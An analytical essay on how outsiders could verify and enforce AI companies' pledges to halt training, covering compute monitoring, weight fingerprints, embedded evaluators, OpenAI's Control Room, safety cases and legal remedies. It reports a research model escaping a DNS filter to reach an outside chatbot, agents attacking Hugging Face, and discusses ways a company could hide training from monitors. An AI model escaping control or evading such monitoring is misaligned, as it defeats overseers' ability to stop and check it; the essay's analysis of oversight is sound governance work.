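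A common limit on the rate of progress would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, a leading company gives up little by supporting pacing, and its support is weak evidence of its intentions. According to TechSpot, the calls for a slowdown helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger or trying to shape regulation in its own favour. His essays don't disprove the second accusation, but a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and a limit that outsiders can check would bind Anthropic too.

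Opponents of any slowdown argue that it gives the lead to rivals who will not stop. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there, Condon reported. OpenAI concedes part of this argument. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company says that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground and that its own pause weakened its competitive position.

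OpenAI probably lost little ground to its rivals in pauses this short. If a company made no progress for 25 days while its rivals' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated, it would fall behind by about 17 per cent on that measure. OpenAI probably fell behind by less, since much of its work continued. A year's halt at the same rate would put a company behind by a factor of about ten, and few boards would accept that unless its rivals halted too. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against the long pauses that might make a real difference to safety than against the short ones OpenAI took.

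Amodei argues that good practice spreads because employees and customers reward it and competitors then copy it. OpenAI's decision to admit embedded assessors, two months after Anthropic promised to do the same, is some evidence for this. But a White House accord had recommended similar steps in the meantime, and OpenAI was under pressure from its own incidents, so Anthropic's example may have had less influence than he suggests.

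## Checking whether an AI company has stopped

Almost everything outsiders know about OpenAI's halts in 2026 came from OpenAI, and nobody else could have supplied much of it. A data centre gives off a lot of heat, but about the same amount whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers. The sceptic's second premise, that outsiders cannot see a breach in time, therefore looks stronger for AI companies than it did for nuclear tests or plutonium reactors.

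### What a halt would have to cover

An AI company has at least five activities that it might promise to stop, and they leave very different traces.

| Activity | What happens | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A new model learns to predict text | Weeks of heavy work on thousands of linked chips; weights that keep changing |
| Reinforcement learning | A model attempts tasks and a grader scores it | Heavy work that resembles serving customers; weights that keep changing |
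| Evaluation | Staff test a model | Short bursts of work; test results; unchanged weights |
| Internal use | Staff work with unreleased models | Account records; a little extra load |
| Research by AI agents | Agents write code and run experiments | Many small jobs; code changes; the agents' own logs |

Only pretraining and reinforcement learning are large enough for an outsider to have much chance of noticing them. A pledge can also divide work differently from the rows of the table. OpenAI's August slowdown stopped some work on its Astra model and allowed the rest, so an observer would have had to distinguish permitted Astra jobs from forbidden ones, possibly running in the same building.

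### The view from outside the fence

Finding a large data centre is easy. A site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts if each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. That is more than 2,000 times as much as a centrifuge plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and substations needed for such a load. Epoch AI combines these images with building permits to estimate the size of the largest American sites.

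Telling what the chips are doing is much harder. In a big pretraining run, they all calculate at once, then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use jumps up and down in a regular rhythm. Serving customers produces a smoother load that rises and falls with the time of day. A monitor could in principle tell the two apart with a meter on the supply line. But the swings can damage the electricity grid, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by Esha Choukse and colleagues, explores ways for operators to smooth them out. An operator who did this for sound engineering reasons would also remove the pattern that the monitor needs to recognize training.

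Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognise because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does when serving customers, but here a grader scores them.

A company that has stopped training might still use as much electricity as before. Suppose that half the chips at the 140-megawatt site train models and half serve customers, and that an idle chip uses a third of its normal power. If the company stops training and leaves those chips idle, consumption falls to about 93 megawatts, which anyone with access to the meter would notice. If it uses them all to serve customers instead, consumption doesn't fall. OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September, so it would have had good reason to do that. Steady consumption is therefore no evidence of cheating. A steep fall is fair evidence that something has stopped, though the company may have moved the work elsewhere.

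Observers who know how many chips a company has can estimate how fast it could break its pledge. If a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in 29 days. An inspector who came once a month might find a training run already finished. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach the same threshold.

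Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a global register of computing hardware, chain-of-custody records for chips, identity checks on buyers and a way to confirm the chips' location after sale. Such a register would make it hard to assemble a large secret cluster, but it couldn't show what the registered chips were being used for.

Cloud companies know more because AI developers rent many of their chips from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which record who used how many chips and when. A single job that occupied 50,000 linked chips for three weeks would be hard to pass off as customer traffic. But those records are private, and all three firms have invested in developers they would be vouching for. If a developer runs its own data centre, no cloud company has records of the chips used there.

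### Fingerprints of a training run

Training changes a model's weights but serving customers doesn't, so an inspector who could compare the weights on a chip from one week to the next could distinguish training from serving. A power meter can't do this reliably.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out a scheme that uses this kind of evidence. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Shavit designed it to enforce rules on large training runs, but most of it would also suit a halt:

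1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later. The fingerprint is a scrambled code like the ones Patton and Podvig proposed for missile silos. It doesn't reveal the weights, but it changes if they change.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals.
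3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register and reads their fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the transcript of a run that led to those weights.
5. The inspector repeats short stretches of that run. Starting from one saved copy of the weights, the calculation should arrive very close to the next copy. It won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently.

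The inspector's job would be simpler during a moratorium, because every new fingerprint should match a model that existed before the halt. The developer would have to explain any that didn't.

Large training runs are the easiest to catch. If a company secretly trained on 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who checked 29 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. For a run on 1,000 chips, the inspector would need to check about 300. Both figures assume that the register is complete and that every chip in the run stored a fingerprint. The scheme would miss evaluation, internal use and most research by agents, because these can be done without changing a model's weights.

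A signed log of jobs could cover those activities too. Each entry would include a code calculated from the previous entry, so nobody could later delete one without breaking the chain of codes. The weak point is a job that nobody logged. An auditor could look for unlogged jobs by comparing the chip-hours in the log with those implied by electricity use, much as inspectors compare plutonium records with what a reactor could have made.

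This accounting works well for short halts but poorly for long ones. During the eleven days of OpenAI's September halt, 100,000 chips could have supplied 26.4 million chip-hours. If the auditor's figures were accurate to within 2 per cent, the company could have hidden about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ run. Over a year, it could hide 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP within the same margin of error. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has disclosed that many of the Claude models released in 2026 took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a company might be able to train a capable model within that margin.

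Chip-level attestation would make all these records harder to forge. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of what software it is running. Anyone can check the signature. Some AI chips already have this feature so that customers can trust the machines they rent. Using it to check on the chip's owner is harder, because the owner has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time to tamper with it.

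Al Ramiah and colleagues would go beyond monitoring. They list offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working, and hardware that cannot exceed a set number of operations. With licensing, a regulator could impose a halt by not renewing the licences, and nobody would have to prove afterwards that the chips had been idle. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready for use, particularly those that need hardware changes.

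| Method | Can it separate training from serving? | How mature is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings and satellite images | Sometimes, for pretraining | In use, mainly to find sites and estimate their size |
| Chip registers | No | Simple in principle, but governments would have to compel owners to register |
| Cloud records | Often, for very large jobs | The records exist, but outsiders can't see them |
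| Signed job logs | Yes, if complete | Ordinary software that still needs an independent check for missing jobs |
| Fingerprints and re-run samples | Yes | Researchers have tried re-running on small models |
| Chip attestation | Possibly | Some chips have it, but not to guard against their owners |

In their July 2025 review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers, three technical and three that rely on people. But they found that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. Only the layers that rely on people would be available for a halt that began next month.

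### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI already runs a system that could supply some of these records. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In OpenAI's September incident, the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for more than two and a half hours.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room pauses a job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alarm or pause the job on its own by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request. A pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly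 stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, research jobs get no output until it is working again.

The drop from two and a half hours to 35 seconds is a great improvement and matters for safety, but it is weak evidence about a moratorium, because a company that can stop its jobs quickly can still leave them all running. The 35-second figure can't show that OpenAI stopped any particular job in any particular week, or that nobody restarted it the next morning.

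Control Room may also be unable to halt all training. It works by withholding a model's output, which reinforcement learning needs constantly, whereas pretraining uses text that already exists. OpenAI says the system connects every research job that generates output from a model, which would not obviously include pretraining. According to 凤凰网, the mechanism covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

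If OpenAI gave an outside assessor a running copy of Control Room's records, signed as the system created them, the company could not change the records of a halt without being detected. The assessor could also pick a job at random and time how long staff took to stop it. Neither step requires new hardware.

### Evaluators with badges

Someone has to read those records, and in 2026 AI companies began letting outsiders do this kind of work. These embedded evaluators have continuing, employee-like access to the company. ABC News describes teams with offices, access badges and company laptops. In his September essay setting out his plan for pacing, Amodei called such teams the key step in making any commitment verifiable. He wanted them to check whether companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models.

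Anthropic announced its first team of outside evaluators, six people from METR, on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company uses outsiders because it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant facts would help malicious people or commercial rivals. It therefore shows those facts to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes METR's access as close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it has begun talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

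OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | A scope agreed separately with each |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
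| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

A publication delay matters more for findings about a halt than for most others. If an assessor discovers that a company has secretly resumed training but must wait a month to publish, the 29-day training run in the earlier example would end before the finding came out. A company that wants others to believe its moratorium should let assessors publish any breach without delay.

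The evaluators need more than access to do reliable work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims under several arrangements, which gives some idea of how much the terms of a review matter. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR said afterwards that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

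*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October 2026, five days after Anthropic's announcement. The reviewers had agreed to do it earlier and did not have the new access. They worked only from the company's internal risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

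Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. But METR was still relying on Anthropic's account of itself. If Anthropic had also left a bad incident out of the internal report, a review based on that report would probably have missed it.

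METR saw much more for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether they mattered, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

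In October, Anthropic had the power to veto the whole review but redacted nothing. In November, it redacted most of the best evidence, most likely because METR had by then seen far more that was worth hiding. An evaluator with deeper access learns more, but everyone else has to take more of its findings on trust.

A verdict on a halt should suffer less from this problem. An assessment of research speed depends on details that rivals would like to have, whereas a statement such as "Training stopped on 20 September and had not restarted by 1 October" reveals almost nothing. However, none of METR's reviews of Anthropic checked for a halt, and to do so the evaluators would need to see job records, computing budgets and the company's full list of clusters.

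Evaluators can also dispute whether a company has reached its trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could not have made that judgement with much confidence without the private data.

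### Are they like bank examiners?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Their daily work may well be similar, but METR has none of the bank examiners' authority at Anthropic. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books and can question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. The bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

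Gyges (2026) argues against the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He says METR isn't independent enough because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and because it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR disclosed both facts. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

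These ties do put METR's independence at risk, and a financial auditor would often have to withdraw over similar ones. But METR's publications don't look like the work of a captured evaluator. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. Staffing is a more practical worry, because six people can follow a few large training runs but not thousands of small experiments by AI agents.

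A company's ability to revoke its evaluators' access is a serious weakness if the evaluators are supposed to make Anthropic do anything, but it matters less for detecting violations. If a company revoked their access during a moratorium, the evaluators could say so, and rivals would conclude that it was cheating. A company that wanted to cheat would do better to let the evaluators stay and do the secret work where they didn't look.

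Legal powers don't guarantee a tough examiner either. While working inside Goldman Sachs as an examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Carmen Segarra secretly recorded meetings. In 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* published recordings that seemed to show some of her colleagues reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected the criticism. METR has one advantage over bank examiners, because it can publish its reports and theirs are confidential.

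### Staff who talk

Three of the six verification layers in Baker and colleagues' review depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. An employee who sees a forbidden training run can report it without a chip register or a power meter.

The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If each person who knows about a secret run independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent when 200 people know and 18 per cent when 20 do. But real employees don't decide independently, because they share a loyalty to the company, a financial stake in it and a sense of what colleagues would think of them. The true figures could therefore be much lower. Several scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was planning with gene-edited embryos, and none of them told the public.

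California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI companies who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This could exclude an engineer who notices that a cluster is busy when it should be idle. A company could widen the protection voluntarily by releasing all its staff from confidentiality about whether the halt is real and giving them the evaluators' phone number.

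This layer is likely to weaken as AI takes over more of the work of building its successors, because fewer people need to know about a training run if agents do most of the work. The agents' logs might then become the best evidence, provided someone outside the company holds a copy.

### The case for starting again

Even perfect proof that training had stopped would not show whether it was safe to resume. Other dangerous industries make this kind of decision with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for resuming training is harder to make than one for deployment, because the model to be trained doesn't exist yet.

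In September, OpenAI grouped its early guidelines for such cases under technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. It hasn't published a case for ending its own halt. On 20 September, a research model that should have been offline reached an outside chatbot, which suggests what that case would need.

In the technical safeguards part of its case, OpenAI would have to show that the next model could not break out. Closing the gap in the DNS filtering would not be enough, because the model found a gap that staff had missed, and the next one might find another. OpenAI should therefore report how many times testers tried to break out, what kinds of route they used, and how many attempts succeeded. It should also report how often the monitoring system catches misbehaviour that staff have planted, and how long the emergency stop takes in an unannounced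 trial.

The operational part would state who watches the alerts, how quickly they must act, and who can restart a job after a stop. The investigation would explain why the model sought outside help and why the automatic shutdown failed, with evidence that the repairs deal with both causes. The case would also need an argument connecting these parts. OpenAI could argue that the new model is unlikely to try to escape, or make the more easily tested claim that it would fail if it tried.

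A good case also includes the conditions under which it stops being valid. If OpenAI gave the model new tools halfway through the run, or if the model proved much more capable than expected, a case based on a weaker model with fewer tools would no longer apply, and training should stop again.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, is organised along these lines, though it concerns existing models. It makes numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. It then lists ways it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is the company's own model and therefore not an impartial reviewer. METR still found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.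 A good structure makes an argument easier to challenge, but this helps only if someone independent can challenge it before training resumes.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, support independent reviewers, and consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future rules. OpenAI can currently both write and accept its own safety case, but these recommendations point towards something like the clinical hold on a drug trial, where the regulator decides when work resumes.

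### Rival states and rival companies

Verification between states starts with the same satellites and chip counts, but without badges that let inspectors into company buildings. ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by how hard they would be to reach. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected an agreement to test models before release to be harder to reach, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself to be harder still.

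Ranking the agreements by how easily anyone could check them changes the order. A ban on using AI to design weapons would be nearly impossible to check, because a state could break it with one existing model on a few chips. An agreement to test models before release would be the easiest to verify, since everyone can see when a model goes on sale and ask for its test results, but it wouldn't cover models that a state kept for itself.

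The speed limit would be hard to agree on and hard to verify. Amodei compares it with Cold War limits on missiles, but satellites can count missile silos and can't measure a rate of self-improvement. Anthropic cooperated with METR and gave it extensive private data, yet METR reports that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. Chinese inspectors in California, or American inspectors in Hangzhou, would get less help and would have more reason to suspect violations.

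A complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of development. A state could switch off entire data centres and let rivals' satellites confirm that they had gone cold, as with a closed reactor. Such demonstrative verification removes the need to distinguish training from serving, but few governments would accept it because it stops both. Rivals would still worry about undisclosed sites and a quick restart. With its chips still in place, a site with 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP a month after the power came back on, whereas the plutonium reactor in the earlier example took eleven months to produce enough metal for a bomb.

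Trust should be easier to establish between companies in the same country, because they answer to the same courts, rent from some of the same cloud providers and hire each other's staff, which makes secrets harder to keep. Elon Musk has proposed that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Because these tests would examine finished products, they would reveal very little about whether a training run had stopped. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to help with monitoring and coordination among the laboratories, and promises detailed proposals on pacing.

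Companies are worse placed than states in one way, though. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from other AI developers, who would most need convincing in a joint halt. The remedy is probably a go-between that both sides already give access to. METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it could tell each whether the other's runs had stopped without revealing how either trains its models.

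## Making a voluntary pledge enforceable

If METR found that Anthropic had secretly resumed training during a halt, it could publish the finding, but it couldn't fine the company or stop the run. The sceptic's fourth premise is that nobody else would punish the breach either. Whether that is true depends on who made the pledge, how they worded it and who has the right to sue.

### When a state's word binds it

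A state can legally bind itself just by making a public announcement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear and carried out two more series of tests, despite an interim order to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. During 1974, French officials repeatedly said that they were about to move testing underground, and on 25 July the president told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last.

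In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests together created a legal obligation. Australia had argued that announcing a move to underground testing was not a promise never to test in the atmosphere again. The majority disagreed and dismissed the case because Australia already had what it wanted.

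Under the Court's test, a statement binds a state if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound. Other states don't have to offer anything in return, or even reply. Judges infer the intention from the wording and the circumstances, and they read a statement narrowly if it limits the state's freedom. Once bound, the state cannot arbitrarily reconsider its commitment.

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) restate the test with some additions. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the state without special authority. The declaration's terms must be "clear and specific". To judge whether a withdrawal is arbitrary, one should consider what the declaration said about withdrawal, how far others relied on the declaration, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

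The weakest part of the 1974 judgment is its finding about intention. De Castro (1974), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*, objected that "not every statement of intent is a promise". He saw no sign that France wanted an obligation as binding as a treaty, and thought its government regarded the statements as political. Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, defended the result but admitted that the Court had avoided a confrontation with France, which might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. He also noted that Australia and New Zealand had not relied on the French statements, since they continued their cases. Franck would have asked whether other states could reasonably take the statements as a commitment. That test suits a moratorium better because outsiders can't observe a government's intentions and have to judge by what it says.

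France never tested in the atmosphere again, but it gave up little because it could already test underground. In June 1995 it announced eight more underground tests in the Pacific, and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen the case. In *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), the judges refused by twelve votes to three because France had promised only to stop atmospheric tests. Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that New Zealand's complaint had always been about radioactive contamination, whether the tests were atmospheric or underground. Marlow's neighbours could expect a reading like the majority's if they sued over the hangar full of tanks.

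### Why most moratoria would fail the test

A conditional declaration can still be binding, but the condition limits what the state must do. In 1985 the Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests and pledged to continue the halt beyond that year only if the United States joined. The United States didn't join, so by January 1986 no court could have enforced the original pledge. A promise to stop "until it is safe" would probably be no easier to enforce unless it defined "safe", because a court that reads doubtful wording narrowly would let the state decide what counts as safe.

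In April 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers gave assurances, with exceptions, that they would not use nuclear weapons against states that had none. Those states doubted that the assurances were legally binding, and the International Law Commission thought the wording confirmed their doubts. The American pledge of 2022 on destructive anti-satellite tests is more likely to be binding, since it is specific and unconditional. But Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it, and only a head of state, head of government or foreign minister has automatic authority to bind a state.

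Even a perfectly worded pledge needs a court with jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. France withdrew its general consent in 1974, during the dispute, and the United States did the same in the 1980s. Russia and China have never given it. Britain has, but since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four also consent. For the main nuclear moratoria, premise 4 is therefore close to true in law, and the realistic punishment for breaking a pledge is that rivals resume testing.

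### Laws about what companies say

Companies can't refuse a domestic court's jurisdiction the way states can refuse an international court's. Several kinds of law could apply to a published pledge.

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they must prove | Main penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order, then fines for breaking it |
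| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, or anyone who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | An injunction or repayment; fines in prosecutors' cases |
| Federal securities law | Regulators and investors | A false statement that matters to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Damages or fines |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A large developer broke its own published safety framework, or misled the public about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
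| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | A developer broke its duties intentionally or negligently | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Contract | The other party | A binding promise and a breach, plus a loss if they want damages | Damages, or sometimes an order to comply |

The FTC has often used consumer law against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order. No public case seems to have applied the same law to a pledge to pause AI development. To bring one, the FTC would have to show that the pledge mattered to the product's buyers. A federal case also looks unlikely at present because President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

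A closer precedent comes from California, where an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike in 1998 over its public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike replied that it was taking part in a political debate, but in 2002 the state's Supreme Court let the case proceed, showing that a company's claims about its own conduct can count as advertising. Nike then settled for $1.5 million. Kasky had not lost anything himself, but since 2004 private plaintiffs suing under the law he used have had to show that they lost money or property.

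Investors can easily show a loss if the share price falls when a breach comes to light, but courts often treat statements of principle as too vague to mislead anyone. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded shareholders when its chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the code expressed aspirations. A false statement that "we stopped training on 20 September" would be much harder to excuse. The securities regulator does pursue specific falsehoods, and in 2024 it fined two small investment firms a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

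Share offerings will make this route more important. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company's lawyers are likely to prefer such a warning to a firm promise to halt, because the warning protects the company from shareholder suits and the promise would expose it to them.

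Laws against deception work much better against a false report than against a change of mind. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later decided not to usually hasn't committed fraud. If it says that it has paused while its chips are still training, it has lied about a fact. So these laws can support verification even where they can't make a company continue a pause.

### Safety frameworks with penalties attached

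California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows the state to penalize developers for breaking commitments as well as for making false statements. Developers with models above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If such a framework included a promise to halt, breaking that promise would be a violation. A company can revise its framework, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

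The law requires a framework but doesn't require it to include a halt. OpenAI's promise to halt development is mainly in a separate document from the one covering its legal duties, so an attorney general trying to enforce the promise might first have to prove that it was part of the required framework. Misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk are unlawful wherever they appear, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

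The first public dispute under SB 53 was over what a company's own safety framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The group had no right to sue, and the attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under the law so far.

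The maximum fine, $1 million, is also tiny for these companies. It can't by itself deter a breach worth more than that, even if detection is certain. Basu reports that in September OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and $1 million is less than a millionth of that. An investigation would probably hurt more than the fine, since it could force the company to disclose documents that embarrass it and help others sue.

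European law allows larger fines, of up to 3 per cent of turnover, which is $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines on developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It doesn't seem to have announced such a fine yet.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter comes close to a conditional moratorium, because signatories agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and makes the first judgement, but its judgement is not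 final because the Commission can demand documents and test the model.

### Contracts and licences

A contract can define a precise trigger and name a third party to judge whether it has been met. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared it had built artificial general intelligence, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Their agreement concerned money and rights to the technology, but two companies could use the same arrangement to decide when a halt begins or ends.

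Marlow's neighbours could similarly pay the company a token sum in return for its promise to keep the ponds dry. If Marlow refilled them, the neighbours could ask a court to order it to stop. The public would have no such right, and the parties could quietly agree to cancel the contract.

The owner of a patent or a model can use licence terms to restrict how others use it. When the Broad Institute licensed its CRISPR gene-editing patents to Monsanto in 2016, it forbade the company to use them for gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. An owner can sue a licensee who breaks such terms, but it can also waive them, and they don't bind the owner itself.

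### The White House accord and the November lawsuit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has none of these enforcement mechanisms. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The quoted text includes no conditions for stopping work, no enforcement body and no consequences for a company that ignores the accord.

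Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls and no auditor had, a state prosecutor could treat the claim as deceptive.

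Six weeks later, on 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

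The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint lists five practices the plaintiffs consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement of AI and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The plaintiffs will have to show that they lost money or property, which for a campaigning group may mean staff time it had to divert. They will also have to persuade a judge to freeze an industry's main work over mostly future harm, and they seem unlikely to succeed.

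If the plaintiffs won, any company that kept developing new models would be in contempt of court, which carries far stronger penalties than anything behind the accord. But the halt would no longer be self-imposed. The case matters for voluntary pledges mainly because the complaint uses the executives' own warnings as evidence against them. A company that explains why it might one day need to pause therefore gives plaintiffs an argument for a court-ordered pause now.

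### Bonds and second keys

A company that wants others to believe its pledge can arrange in advance to be penalized for breaking it. It could post a bond, money that an independent agent holds and gives away if the company breaks its word. Some governments already require similar bonds. American coal companies, for example, must post one before they start a surface mine, and lose it if they don't restore the land.

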